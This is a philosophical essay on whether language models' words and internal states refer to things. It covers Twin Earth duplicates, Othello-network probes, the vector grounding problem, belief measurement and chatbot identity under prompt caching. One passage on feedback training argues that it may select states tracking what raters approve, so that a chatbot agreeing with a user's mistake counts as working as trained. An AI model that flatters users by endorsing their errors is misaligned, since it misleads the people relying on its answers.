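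Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models *circumvent* the problem of how symbols get their meaning, rather than solve it, by using text to which people have already given meaning. They compare the set of propositions that a person in a situation *h* concludes from consulting reliable sources, P_human(h), with the set that the person concludes from questioning a model, P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), that is, if it supports no conclusion that the sources don't. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin would be unsound. In both cases a person interprets the text. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a model inherits the results of people's contact with the world without having any such contact itself.

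That conclusion is compatible with the words referring. Text on the human route also needs an interpreter, so the reader's part in the model's route doesn't show that the model's text is any less meaningful than Luke's. Floridi and colleagues count reading as one way people come to know about Paris, and reading is Luke's only link with Peano. But Luke has met people and done sums, so he has a good idea of what it is for someone to prove something, whereas a text-only model has borrowed every word it has from other speakers.

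Mandelkern and Linzen's last thought experiment is about borrowing reference on this scale. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to exchange ordinary messages, and one day he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that he has referred to Peano. But Izzy is human, so we may be crediting him with a mind for reasons that don't apply to a language model. On Millikan's theory, for instance, he has ways of learning that evolved and the model doesn't.

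Putnam's complaint that his machine would go on producing sentences about apples if there were none left applies to Izzy too. It also applies to Luke, who talks about Peano even though Peano died in 1932. So someone can refer to a thing even if they would talk about it in the same way whether or not it still existed. Perhaps they couldn't if this were true of everything they talked about, as Davidson would probably say. But Davidson's point is about what a thinker needs in order to have thoughts, and the words on Izzy's screen could refer even if Izzy had none.

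The table compares these positions.

| Position | Do the words refer? | Does the model refer? | Does the model have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model belongs to the community | Left open | Left open |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, most of them derivatively | Perhaps | Coined names are some evidence that it does |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes | Set aside | Not needed for meaning |
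| Cappelen and Dever, in their recent book | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Floridi and colleagues | Only through the people who write and read them | No | No |
| Baggio and Murphy | No, but the text can be about things | No | Doubtful |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No | None about what the words name |

Language-processing researchers are also divided. In a 2022 survey, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

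### The same numbers and a different history

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use another thought experiment against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on this community's text would have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and give the same outputs as a model trained on ours. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But English\* is intelligible to the people who speak it. The case shows only that a model isn't sensitive to *which* meanings its training text has, and an externalist would expect that.

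Suppose that by 1750 people on Earth and on Twin Earth have written exactly the same text, and that engineers train one model on each planet's text, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The two models will have identical weights. If both produce the sentence "water quenches thirst" and Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the Earth model's sentence is about H₂O and the Twin Earth model's is about XYZ. Nobody has to assume that XYZ could function as water does in a living cell, because the engineers can use the same kind of computer for both models. They can also check that the models run the same formal operations by comparing the weights, which nobody could do with Oscar and Twin Oscar. A defender of wide computation such as Rescorla could still say that the computations differ if the models' internal states have different contents.

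Baggio and Murphy consider a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They think we would obviously learn nothing about reference from its fluent output. An externalist can agree and add a third model to the pair, trained on trails that happen to match the Earth text letter for letter. It has the same weights as the other two, but nobody ever used its training text to refer to anything, so on the inheritance view its sentence containing "water" isn't about any liquid.

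The third model, trained on ant trails, resembles Swampman. If language models have no beliefs, this case shows only that computation doesn't determine what a program's printed words refer to, which a defender of computational sufficiency can accept. But if the models trained on human text have beliefs, and those beliefs get their contents only from the text's history, then the third model has no beliefs, even though it runs the same computation.

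## A network trained on Othello moves: what a model's internal states are about

Even if a language model's words refer to things, the vectors inside it might not be about anything. This is hard to investigate in a chatbot, because its training text covers almost every subject. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a much simpler case, a network trained only on records of Othello games.

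### A game as a sixty-word language

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 tiles. It starts with two black and two white discs in the middle of the board, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The record of a game lists the names of the tiles played, such as C5 or E6, in order, but not the colours of the discs.

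The four middle tiles are occupied from the start, so a record uses only 60 names. Li and colleagues treated these as a vocabulary of 60 words and each game as a sentence. They trained a small transformer to predict the next move, just as a language model learns to predict the next word. The network had random initial weights and never received the rules or a picture of the board, so it started with no information even about which tiles are neighbours.

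Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on about 80% of some 140,000 games from championship players, and another on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. They then checked whether the move each network rated most likely was legal in games outside the training data. The network trained on random games picked an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship network 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation doesn't explain these results, because a network trained on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games outside its training data.

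### Reading the board from the activations

To find out how the network did this, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small, separate classifiers. A probe takes the activations, the numbers in one layer of the network after a given move, and predicts whether a particular tile is black, white or empty. The researchers can work out the true board position from the list of moves, so they can train the probe on some positions and test it on others. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can also combine them in more complicated ways.

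A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A better comparison is a probe trained on a network with random weights, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The table gives the lowest error rate that the probes reached in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
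| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The first row matters because a powerful probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves. If it could, it should have done about as well on the network with random weights.

The network might still carry this information without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues took a position in which E6, for example, was white, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified E6 as black. They then let the network finish its prediction. They had to change several layers in a row, because when they changed only one, the next layer partly restored the original position using information from the earlier moves. They did this for 1,000 positions that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's top predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position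 in the first set and 0.06 in the second. Without the change, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. The network was therefore predicting moves for the altered board instead of the one the recorded game had produced.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same network, the one trained on random games. Both results could be right if one probe labels each disc by its colour and the other by whether it belongs to the player about to move. A black disc belongs to that player on Black's turns and to the opponent on White's. A linear probe might therefore easily recover ownership but not colour, which depends on both ownership and turn.

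Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. They found that the models learned very similar features of the board, and they report up to 99% accuracy in matching those features to the board without supervision. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the earlier experiments.

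### The same records from a field of moss

These experiments don't address what makes the network's states about Othello boards rather than something else with the same pattern. Suppose that on another planet nobody plays games, but botanists keep square fields of 64 plots that can each hold dark or light moss. Each field starts with four clumps in the middle, and two botanists take turns planting. When a new clump traps clumps of the other kind in a line, the trapped moss changes colour. A new clump that traps nothing dies before anyone records it. The botanists name the plots the way we name the tiles on an Othello board.

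Their records could match ours move for move, so engineers on the two planets could end up with identical networks, as with the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth text. Every probe would have the same error rate on both planets, and every intervention the same effect. It seems natural to say that one network's states are about discs and the other's are about moss, even though the networks are internally identical.

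A version of this question already arises for the two real networks. People played the championship games, but a program generated the 20 million random ones, and it must have kept track of each position to determine which moves were legal. So the activations of the network trained on random games may never have had any connection to a physical disc.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the general difficulty for AI systems that manipulate symbols, calling it the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar marks using other unfamiliar marks, so the learner never finds out what any of them are about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a similar problem arises for language models, which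 compute with vectors, and ask how those vectors could be about things in the world independently of how people interpret them.

Researchers use "grounding" for several kinds of link. A system's representation of football might be linked to its representations of kicking a ball, or a chatbot's answers to entries in a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that these links connect representations only with other representations. Referential grounding, as they call it, connects a representation with the thing it represents, and they think the grounding problem is only about this kind.

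Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the difference with an imaginary brain implant that records everything its wearer sees, hears and does. A network trained on the recordings of millions of people learns to continue any recording convincingly, and it links its representations of words to those of sights and movements. But the network has learned only from recordings, much as a language model learns only from text, so these links, however close, don't by themselves make it represent the world. They conclude that adding images or a robot body to a language model is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

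The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

### Where the records came from

The first condition distinguishes the networks on the two planets, because our championship network's activations carry information about games people played and the botanists' network's activations carry information about moss. The network trained on random games is more like the brain that has always been in a vat, since its signals come from a program.

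A language model is causally connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in the same chain, so they think its indirect connection doesn't prevent its internal states from being about the world. This extends Mandelkern and Linzen's point about Peano from a model's words to its internal states.

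Causal connections can't be the whole answer. Smoke carries information about fire without representing it. An activation that varies with the colour of the disc on E6 also varies with the list of moves, the file that stored the list, and perhaps the players' plans. We need to explain why the activation represents the disc rather than something else in this causal chain. We also need to explain how the activation could be wrong, which simple causal theories struggle to do.

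### What training selected

Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition is meant to explain error. They argue that training can keep the states of a network that carry useful information, as evolution did in the frog's visual system. If such a state occurs when things are not as it indicates, it misrepresents them.

A language model's immediate function is to predict the next word, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns the further training that developers give chatbots, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. The developers train a second model to predict these rankings and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model the function of producing true statements,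 and that states that help it answer correctly persist because they carry information about how things are.

But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they had all read Luke's article, they would have rewarded the answer that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and training would have strengthened whatever states produced it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters are right about most of the facts they check, so states that track the facts usually help. A frog's visual system can have the function of detecting insects even though pellets sometimes fool it. But states that track what raters will approve of would have earned at least as much reward, including when the raters were wrong. If training selected those states, a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake may be performing its function.

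In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict may sometimes be enough to make a network's internal states about something, giving the example of a network trained on the moves of a board game. States that track the board help to predict the next legal move, so training keeps them. This explains the intervention experiments well. When Li and colleagues changed the activations for E6, they made the network misrepresent the game in its input, and it then predicted moves that fitted the mistake.

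The botanists can say the same about moss, however, so the second condition doesn't distinguish the two networks. Training adjusted both sets of weights in exactly the same way, to reduce errors in predicting the same lists of names. Whether a network has the function of tracking discs or moss depends on the first condition, what produced the records. Selection then makes it possible for the network's states to be wrong about what produced them.

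*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately claim only that some internal states have content, which they think a system could have without a mind. That claim is enough to raise the question of what computation fixes, because two identical networks could have states about different things even if neither has beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind of grounding that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

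### Matching the structure of a board

Another possibility is that the states are about the board because they are organised like it. Language models show some matches of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which GPT-3, given the numerical codes for some colour words, produced good codes for related colours it had not been shown. Other researchers mapped the vectors of models trained only on text onto those of models trained only on images.

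Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a match is enough for representation, because matches are too easy to find. We can number any 64 pebbles and the 64 squares of an Othello board, and call two pebbles neighbours if the squares with the same numbers touch. The pebbles then match the layout of the board, but they don't represent it. Searle's claim about his wall relied on the same freedom to choose a mapping.

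The intervention experiments can be taken to confirm that the network's states match the board in how they change as well as how they are arranged. That rules out the pebbles but not the field of moss, which changes in the same way. It also doesn't determine which tile a state is about. If we rotate an Othello board by half a turn, the starting position looks the same and every legal game becomes another legal game. C5 becomes F4 and D6 becomes E3, so the states that match C5 and its surroundings match F4 and its surroundings equally well. A state is connected with C5 rather than F4 because someone wrote "C5" when a disc went there, which is a fact about where the records came from.

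Words such as "and" and "or" may be exceptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that structure fully settles the meaning of logical words, so a language model that has learned how these words connect sentences may already mean the same thing by them as we do.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, would reject the search for something outside the network. They defend a version of the view that meaning is conceptual role, which Block proposed as an account of narrow content. On their view, the meaning of "postage stamp" depends mainly on how it connects to paying, letters and delivery. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. Since nobody has considered all of these possible stamps, Piantadosi and Hill argue that reference can't determine the concept. They also point out that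 we can think about a "king of San Francisco", although there isn't one.

They expect language models to have learned many of these connections, because people's own concepts shaped the text. Someone can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced those movements, and a model might likewise recover the relations among concepts from the sentences people used those concepts to write. They conclude that we can tell what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or design.

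The externalist holds nearly the opposite, and the example of postage stamps doesn't settle the dispute. Putnam's account of samples doesn't require speakers to have considered everything their words apply to. Piantadosi and Hill say that discovering water's composition enriched the concept and even changed what the word referred to. Mandelkern and Linzen think the word had referred to H₂O all along.

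For Piantadosi and Hill, the Othello network and the moss network must have the same content, apart from anything that reference contributes. Perhaps a state in either network represents that one side holds a certain place, without representing anything about discs or moss, which seems a reasonable description of what the networks share. But Piantadosi and Hill also claim that the right relationships between concepts allow us to determine reference, and here they don't. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly object that indefinitely many systems of concepts are internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to connect one of them with our world. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this and say that the networks lack reference, since they treat it as one optional aspect of meaning.

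The table sets out what each answer implies.

| What settles the content | The Othello networks | The moss network | A language model trained on public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source of the data | Boards in real matches, or positions in the program that generated the games | Moss | The things that people wrote about |
| Selection in training, together with the source | The same, but the states can be wrong | Moss, but the states can be wrong | Matters of fact, if feedback rewards truth; less clear without feedback |
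| Structural match alone | Anything organised in the same way | The same as for Othello | Perhaps the meanings of logical words |
| Role within the network | A place that one side holds | The same as for Othello | Much of what words mean to people, with or without reference |

### What a probe can settle

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick has argued that whether a model's representations have the structure grounding is supposed to provide is ultimately an empirical question, which thought experiments alone can't answer. We can settle a good deal with probes. If no probe could recover the board, and no change in the activations produced the moves we'd expect on a different board, we would have little reason to think that the network represented a board. Li and colleagues' results count strongly against the idea that the network had merely memorised which moves tend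 to follow which.

Probes can also help us choose between labels such as "black" and "belongs to the player about to move". A black disc belongs to that player only on Black's turns, so we can test which label fits the activations more simply. The best description may be one that people wouldn't think of. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents might be partly "alien", because its training rewarded different things from the ones that shaped human concepts.

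But a probe can't show which of two labels is right if the labels always apply together. Li and colleagues trained their probes on activations paired with the true state of a tile, which they knew because they knew the rules of Othello and where the records came from. The botanists would train the same probe on the same activations and call its three outputs dark moss, light moss and bare ground. Yuan and Søgaard's unsupervised method has the same problem, since they too needed to have an Othello board in mind to compare the features with. The experiments can show which states of the network go together, but not which class of things in the world they go with, as in Shagrir's example of the neuron that responds to green and red objects.

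Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: natural information, statistical encoding and representation. Tree rings carry natural information about a tree's age because the two vary together. A network's activations also compress regularities in its data, which Wu calls statistical encoding. Most theories of mind try to explain representation in a fuller sense. A state represents in this sense only if it stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards, not only an observer's.

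A successful probe shows at least the first of these. The interventions show that the network uses what the probe found, but the moss case makes it doubtful that this use is sensitive to content, because the use would be the same if the content were different. After Li and colleagues changed one layer, a later layer restored the original disc. The simpler explanation is that the later layer was still receiving information from the unaltered moves, though one might also take the restoration as a sign that the network has its own standards of error.

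### Measuring a model's beliefs

Beliefs and desires are attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that E6 is black. In 2025 Chalmers proposed that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of such attitudes and aim to keep a running log of what a system believes and wants. For the Othello network, the log might begin with a list of occupied tiles. The researchers would have to decide whether to write "disc" or "moss", so they would need a theory of content as well as a probe.

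Other researchers have looked for beliefs in what models do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a single number can predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same uncertain fact. In one of their three settings, the model receives a patient's medical details, and the fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. They ask for a probability, a decision about testing, a response to a bet, and so on, 16 questions in all for each of 500 cases. They infer a number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance that the model chooses yes is given by

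logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z), and a and b are constants for each question. If z is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. With a = 0 and b = 2, the formula squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the model says yes about 94% of the time.

For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. The predictions ranked the model's responses correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation. Results were similar in the other settings, which were a game where players have to identify a hidden werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Less capable models did much worse. Using two numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

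This is good evidence that capable models answer coherently, at least in problems of this kind. If the interpretationism that Lederman and Mahowald rely on is true, it is also evidence that the models have beliefs, though Smolin and Wilder set aside whether it is true. The number z does not identify which proposition the model believes to that degree. Smolin and Wilder know the proposition is that this patient has chronic kidney disease because they chose the question.

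Suppose that on Twin Earth a different kidney disease, which people there call "chronic kidney disease", produces the same medical records and textbooks. Smolin and Wilder's method would yield the same z for each patient when applied to a model trained there. An interpretationist can still say that the two models have different beliefs, because a good interpreter takes a system's surroundings into account. But the interpreter would be relying on facts about the two planets that don't appear in the models' answers.

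## Identical conversations with one language model: the same computation about different people

Nobody can build the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth text, but an ordinary chatbot can produce a similar pair of duplicates. Suppose Nina and Omar, who have never met, each have a brother called John. Each opens a new conversation with the same chatbot and types "My brother John hasn't called me for a month. Is he angry with me?" Both get the reply "John hasn't called you for a month, but that doesn't mean he is angry." Nina is right about the month, but Omar has forgotten that his brother called two weeks ago.

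If the chatbot's words refer to anything, "John" refers to Nina's brother in the reply to her and to Omar's brother in the reply to him, so the first half of the reply is true in Nina's conversation and false in Omar's. Yet the same weights processed the same words in both conversations. We assume the service gives the model no other information about the users, such as their names or earlier conversations.

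### Whether the two computations match

A model produces its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Above zero, the sampler sometimes picks a less probable token, so Nina and Omar could easily get different replies. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so identical messages should get identical replies.

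In practice, identical prompts often don't get identical replies. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. But the first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. At the 103rd, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". A reply as short as the one about John might therefore match every time, though this test covered only one model and one prompt.

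The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several people's requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions, so Nina's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service when she sends her message. Many engineers instead blame the chip's cores, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation, because a chip that repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same answer each time.

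When the researchers rewrote the operations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the system ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for another version, which also lets users fix the sampler's random choices and so repeat a reply even above temperature zero.

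So the premise that Nina's and Omar's computations match is false for many real pairs of conversations but true for others. The argument from duplicates needs only one matching pair, and a server of this kind can produce as many as we like. When the computations differ, the cause is the load on the server, which has nothing to do with either John.

### One stored computation for two people

Sometimes identical conversations share one computation. As a model reads a message, each attention step computes two vectors for every token, one that later tokens draw on and one that helps set the attention weights. The system stores these vectors so that it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation before each new token. With prompt caching, it also reuses them for other requests. According to *Advanced Prompt Caching at Scale* (Dugan 2026), common programs for running models compare each incoming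 prompt with the beginnings of earlier ones and recompute only what they need to.

Suppose Nina's message arrives first and Omar's reaches the same copy of the model a minute later. The system can then answer Omar using the vectors it computed when it processed Nina's message. The technique allows this, but it won't always happen. If a service divides requests evenly among N copies, Omar's has a 1/N chance of reaching the copy that processed Nina's, and the service might keep different customers' stored vectors separate for privacy.

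It is hard to say which John the stored vectors are about, if they are about anyone. They can't be about Omar's brother when the system computes them, because Omar hasn't written yet. If they are about Nina's brother, the system answers Omar's question using a state that is about a stranger. It seems better to say that they are about a particular John only relative to a conversation. Similarly, if a teacher writes "Ask your mother to sign this" on the board, the same inscription refers to a different mother for each child.

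Caching also removes the two separate states inside the thinker that internalists relied on earlier, in Chalmers's answer to the Mirror Man case. While the system is reading Omar's message from the cache, there is only one state. Whatever makes one use of the vectors concern Omar's brother must lie outside them, in the connection between this conversation and Omar. Once the system starts to write separate replies, it has separate states again, and Chalmers's answer can apply.

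### Why this is weaker evidence than Twin Earth

The example involves two real men, and a sentence about one isn't a sentence about the other, so nobody could object that XYZ is impossible or that one broad concept covers both liquids. But the example depends on the indexical word "my", and internalists have never denied that the reference of such words varies with the speaker. Nina's and Omar's conversations differ in the same way as Ana's and Ben's thoughts about the bear. A function from contexts to contents easily handles both conversations by mapping each to the writer's brother John.

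The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes beliefs *of* a particular thing from beliefs that we report with "that". You can believe *of* a particular thing that it is thirst-quenching only if the thing exists, so this kind of belief depends on the surroundings in a fairly obvious way. Philosophers disagree mainly about the second kind, such as the belief that water quenches thirst. The chatbot's state, if it is a belief at all, looks more like the first kind, a belief *of* John that he hasn't called.

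Caching takes a state from one conversation and uses it in another, which resembles the trip to Twin Earth that Burge used to distinguish "here" from "water". Like "here", "my brother John" changes its reference at once. If the message had also mentioned water, that word would have referred to H₂O in both conversations, because its reference comes from the people who wrote the training text, if it comes from anywhere. The example therefore confirms that computation doesn't fix the reference of indexical words, but externalists needed an argument about words like "water".

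A case without the brothers is closer to Burge's arthritis case. Suppose Nina in Chicago and Omar in Leeds each ask the chatbot, "Is football dangerous for children?" Nina is asking about a game with helmets and Omar about one without. The question contains no indexical, and its meaning differs because their communities use "football" differently. It is much less clear what "football" refers to in the chatbot's reply. If the reply takes its meaning from the person who asked, the chatbot's two states differ as Bert's and Ernie's do. If it takes its meaning from the training text, which contains both uses, the word may mean the same thing in both replies or have no definite reference. An internalist could reasonably say that the chatbot has one ambiguous state and that Nina and Omar each interpret it in their own way.

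### Who is doing the thinking

The comparison with Ana and Ben assumes that each conversation has its own thinker, which is a substantial assumption about a chatbot. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to say that a system behaves as if it had beliefs, without claiming that the beliefs are real. He thinks quasi-agents are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware.

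In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out the main candidates and add two of their own. The table applies them to Nina and Omar.

| What the thinker is | Thinkers that reply to Nina and Omar | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model, meaning its design and weights | One | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| A physical instance, meaning hardware running the model | One if the same hardware serves both | Several machines may take turns at one conversation |
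| A virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation | Two | A service may switch models halfway through |
| A thread, meaning virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another | Two | One thinker may be spread over several models |
| An instance-persona, meaning the part of a virtual instance in which one character is active | At least two | One conversation may contain several |
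| A model-persona, meaning the mechanisms in a model that produce one character | One if the same character answers both | It appears in conversations that share no memory |

If the thinker is the model, the example becomes harder for internalists, because it is then a real version of Mirror Man, in which one thinker has two matching thoughts about different men at the same time and in the same world. A function whose context is only the thinker, the time and the world can't distinguish these thoughts. The obvious repair is to add the conversation to the context. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object to repairs of this kind, but this one seems reasonable, since we already need to know which conversation a reply belongs to in order to know who "you" refers to.

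The physical instance is a poor candidate for other reasons. One conversation may be processed in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may process many conversations at once. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers computations that would give rise to consciousness if run separately. Clusters of chips interweave them, so it is unclear how many minds we should count.

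Jonathan Birch doubts that anyone persists through a conversation with a chatbot, and calls the impression that someone does a "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, a forum post that disputes his argument, describes his comparison with British doctors. Patients used to see the same doctor each time, and now they see a different one who reads the notes. Better notes wouldn't turn the new doctor into the old one. Birch thinks a chatbot's later states have a similarly weak connection with its earlier ones, because the earlier states determine little about the later ones.

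The post answers that the comparison would be fair only if the new doctor had the same brain as the old one and had lived through exactly the same experiences. It also repeats Chalmers's analogy that an online shopping cart may run on several machines around the world but is still a real cart that we can put things in. Birch did add a footnote about temperature zero, where each state determines the next. The Feynman experiment shows that this is true of an ordinary server only if we also take into account how busy it is.

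Beckmann and Butlin think that Birch overlooks the stored vectors. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, they count 64,000 connections from the first 100 tokens of a text to the next one, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active before the line began, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. A transcript wouldn't contain this plan, so a different model that took over after "His hunger" would have to build its own states from the text and might end the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer virtual instances to Chalmers's threads, and say that a conversation that changes models in this way hosts two minds in succession.

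But when a conversation moves between servers that run the same model, the new server normally rebuilds the stored vectors from the transcript, and they come out almost exactly the same. Beckmann and Butlin allow that this might be one virtual instance whose states the system periodically reconstructs. The case of Nina and Omar raises a problem for this reading. If Nina's conversation moves to a new server, the vectors that the new server rebuilds match Omar's as closely as they match hers, since the transcripts are the same. Nothing in the computation makes the result a continuation of her conversation rather than his. It continues hers because the transcript came from her and the next reply will go to her. So on this view, outside facts help determine which thinker there is, as well as what it is thinking about.

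The two conversations may soon differ. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, split the run into branches, and compared the beliefs they could infer from each branch. They found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons, so it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the base model's. If Omar now mentions the call he forgot, his instance should stop treating the silence as a month long, while Nina's has no reason to change.

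The persona views come from evidence that models settle into a small number of recognisable characters. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers had three models play 275 roles and recorded their average activations. In Gemma, whose activations have more than 4,000 dimensions, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important direction in all three models ran from the helpful assistant to characters such as ghosts and demons. A long conversation can push a model from the assistant towards a character that claims to be conscious. On the instance-persona view, that change replaces one mind with another. One could object that a character is more like a personality than a person. Phineas Gage's personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, but most people think he was the same man. Beckmann and Butlin reply that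 bodily continuity, which supports that judgment about Gage, matters less for a chatbot.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) proposes that the characters we talk to emerge from the interplay between user and model, as each tries to predict the other. If Omar helps to constitute the character he talks to, his character and Nina's were never duplicates, because he and Nina are different people. Copying the model's computation would then copy only part of what the mind depends on, just as, on Robert Wilson's view, copying what happens in the head of someone multiplying with pencil and paper would copy only part of the computation.

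### Knowing which John you are thinking of

Boghossian used his unwitting traveller between Earth and Twin Earth to argue that externalism threatens self-knowledge. In more detail, the argument goes like this:

1. To know something, you have to be able to rule out the relevant alternatives.
2. The traveller has spent long periods on both planets. When he thinks about water, it is a relevant alternative that he is thinking about XYZ.
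3. He can't rule this out by introspection, because the two thoughts would seem exactly the same to him.
4. So he doesn't know by introspection that he is thinking about water.

People might answer that they can ignore the alternative because nobody moves them between planets. A chatbot is less able to give this reply, because it has millions of users, and many of them have a brother called John.

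Burge's answer, that a thought about one's own thought inherits its content, works well for the chatbot. If it then tells Nina "I said that John hasn't called you", the name refers to whichever man it referred to the first time. The chatbot can't refer to Omar's brother by mistake, and it doesn't need to compare the two men to get the reference right. But Boghossian also raised a problem about memory. Suppose we tell the traveller about the switches and ask him tomorrow what he was thinking today. He won't be able to answer, although he seems to have forgotten nothing, so Boghossian concluded that he never knew. Burge later replied that memory can preserve the content of a past thought without the thinker having to identify it again. The traveller who remembers yesterday's thought is still thinking about whatever it was about, even if he can't say which liquid that is.

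The stored vectors do something similar for a chatbot, since a later sentence draws on the states that produced the earlier one. But suppose Nina hands her phone to Omar, who doesn't mention the change and types "Should I ring John tonight?" The chatbot replies "Yes, John would probably like to hear from you." The word "you" now refers to Omar. It is harder to say whom "John" refers to, because Omar means his own brother and everything the chatbot has stored came from Nina. If Omar asks which John it means, it will probably answer "your brother, who hasn't called for a month", mixing up the two men. A person on a telephone helpline would make the same mistake if a new caller took over without saying so. We would usually say that this person knows their own mind but missed the change of caller.

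Experiments can test whether what a model reports about itself depends on its internal states. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small one on Qwen 3 32B. They gave the model a conversation in which it had begun calling itself conscious. Without changing the text, they edited the stored vectors for the model's own past words, shifting them by about 15% towards the helpful assistant in some of the middle layers. They asked "who are you?" ten times with the edit and ten times without it. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. They also asked 12 further questions, with ten answers to each, and a second model scored the replies from 0 for the ordinary assistant to 9 for the conscious-seeming character. The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

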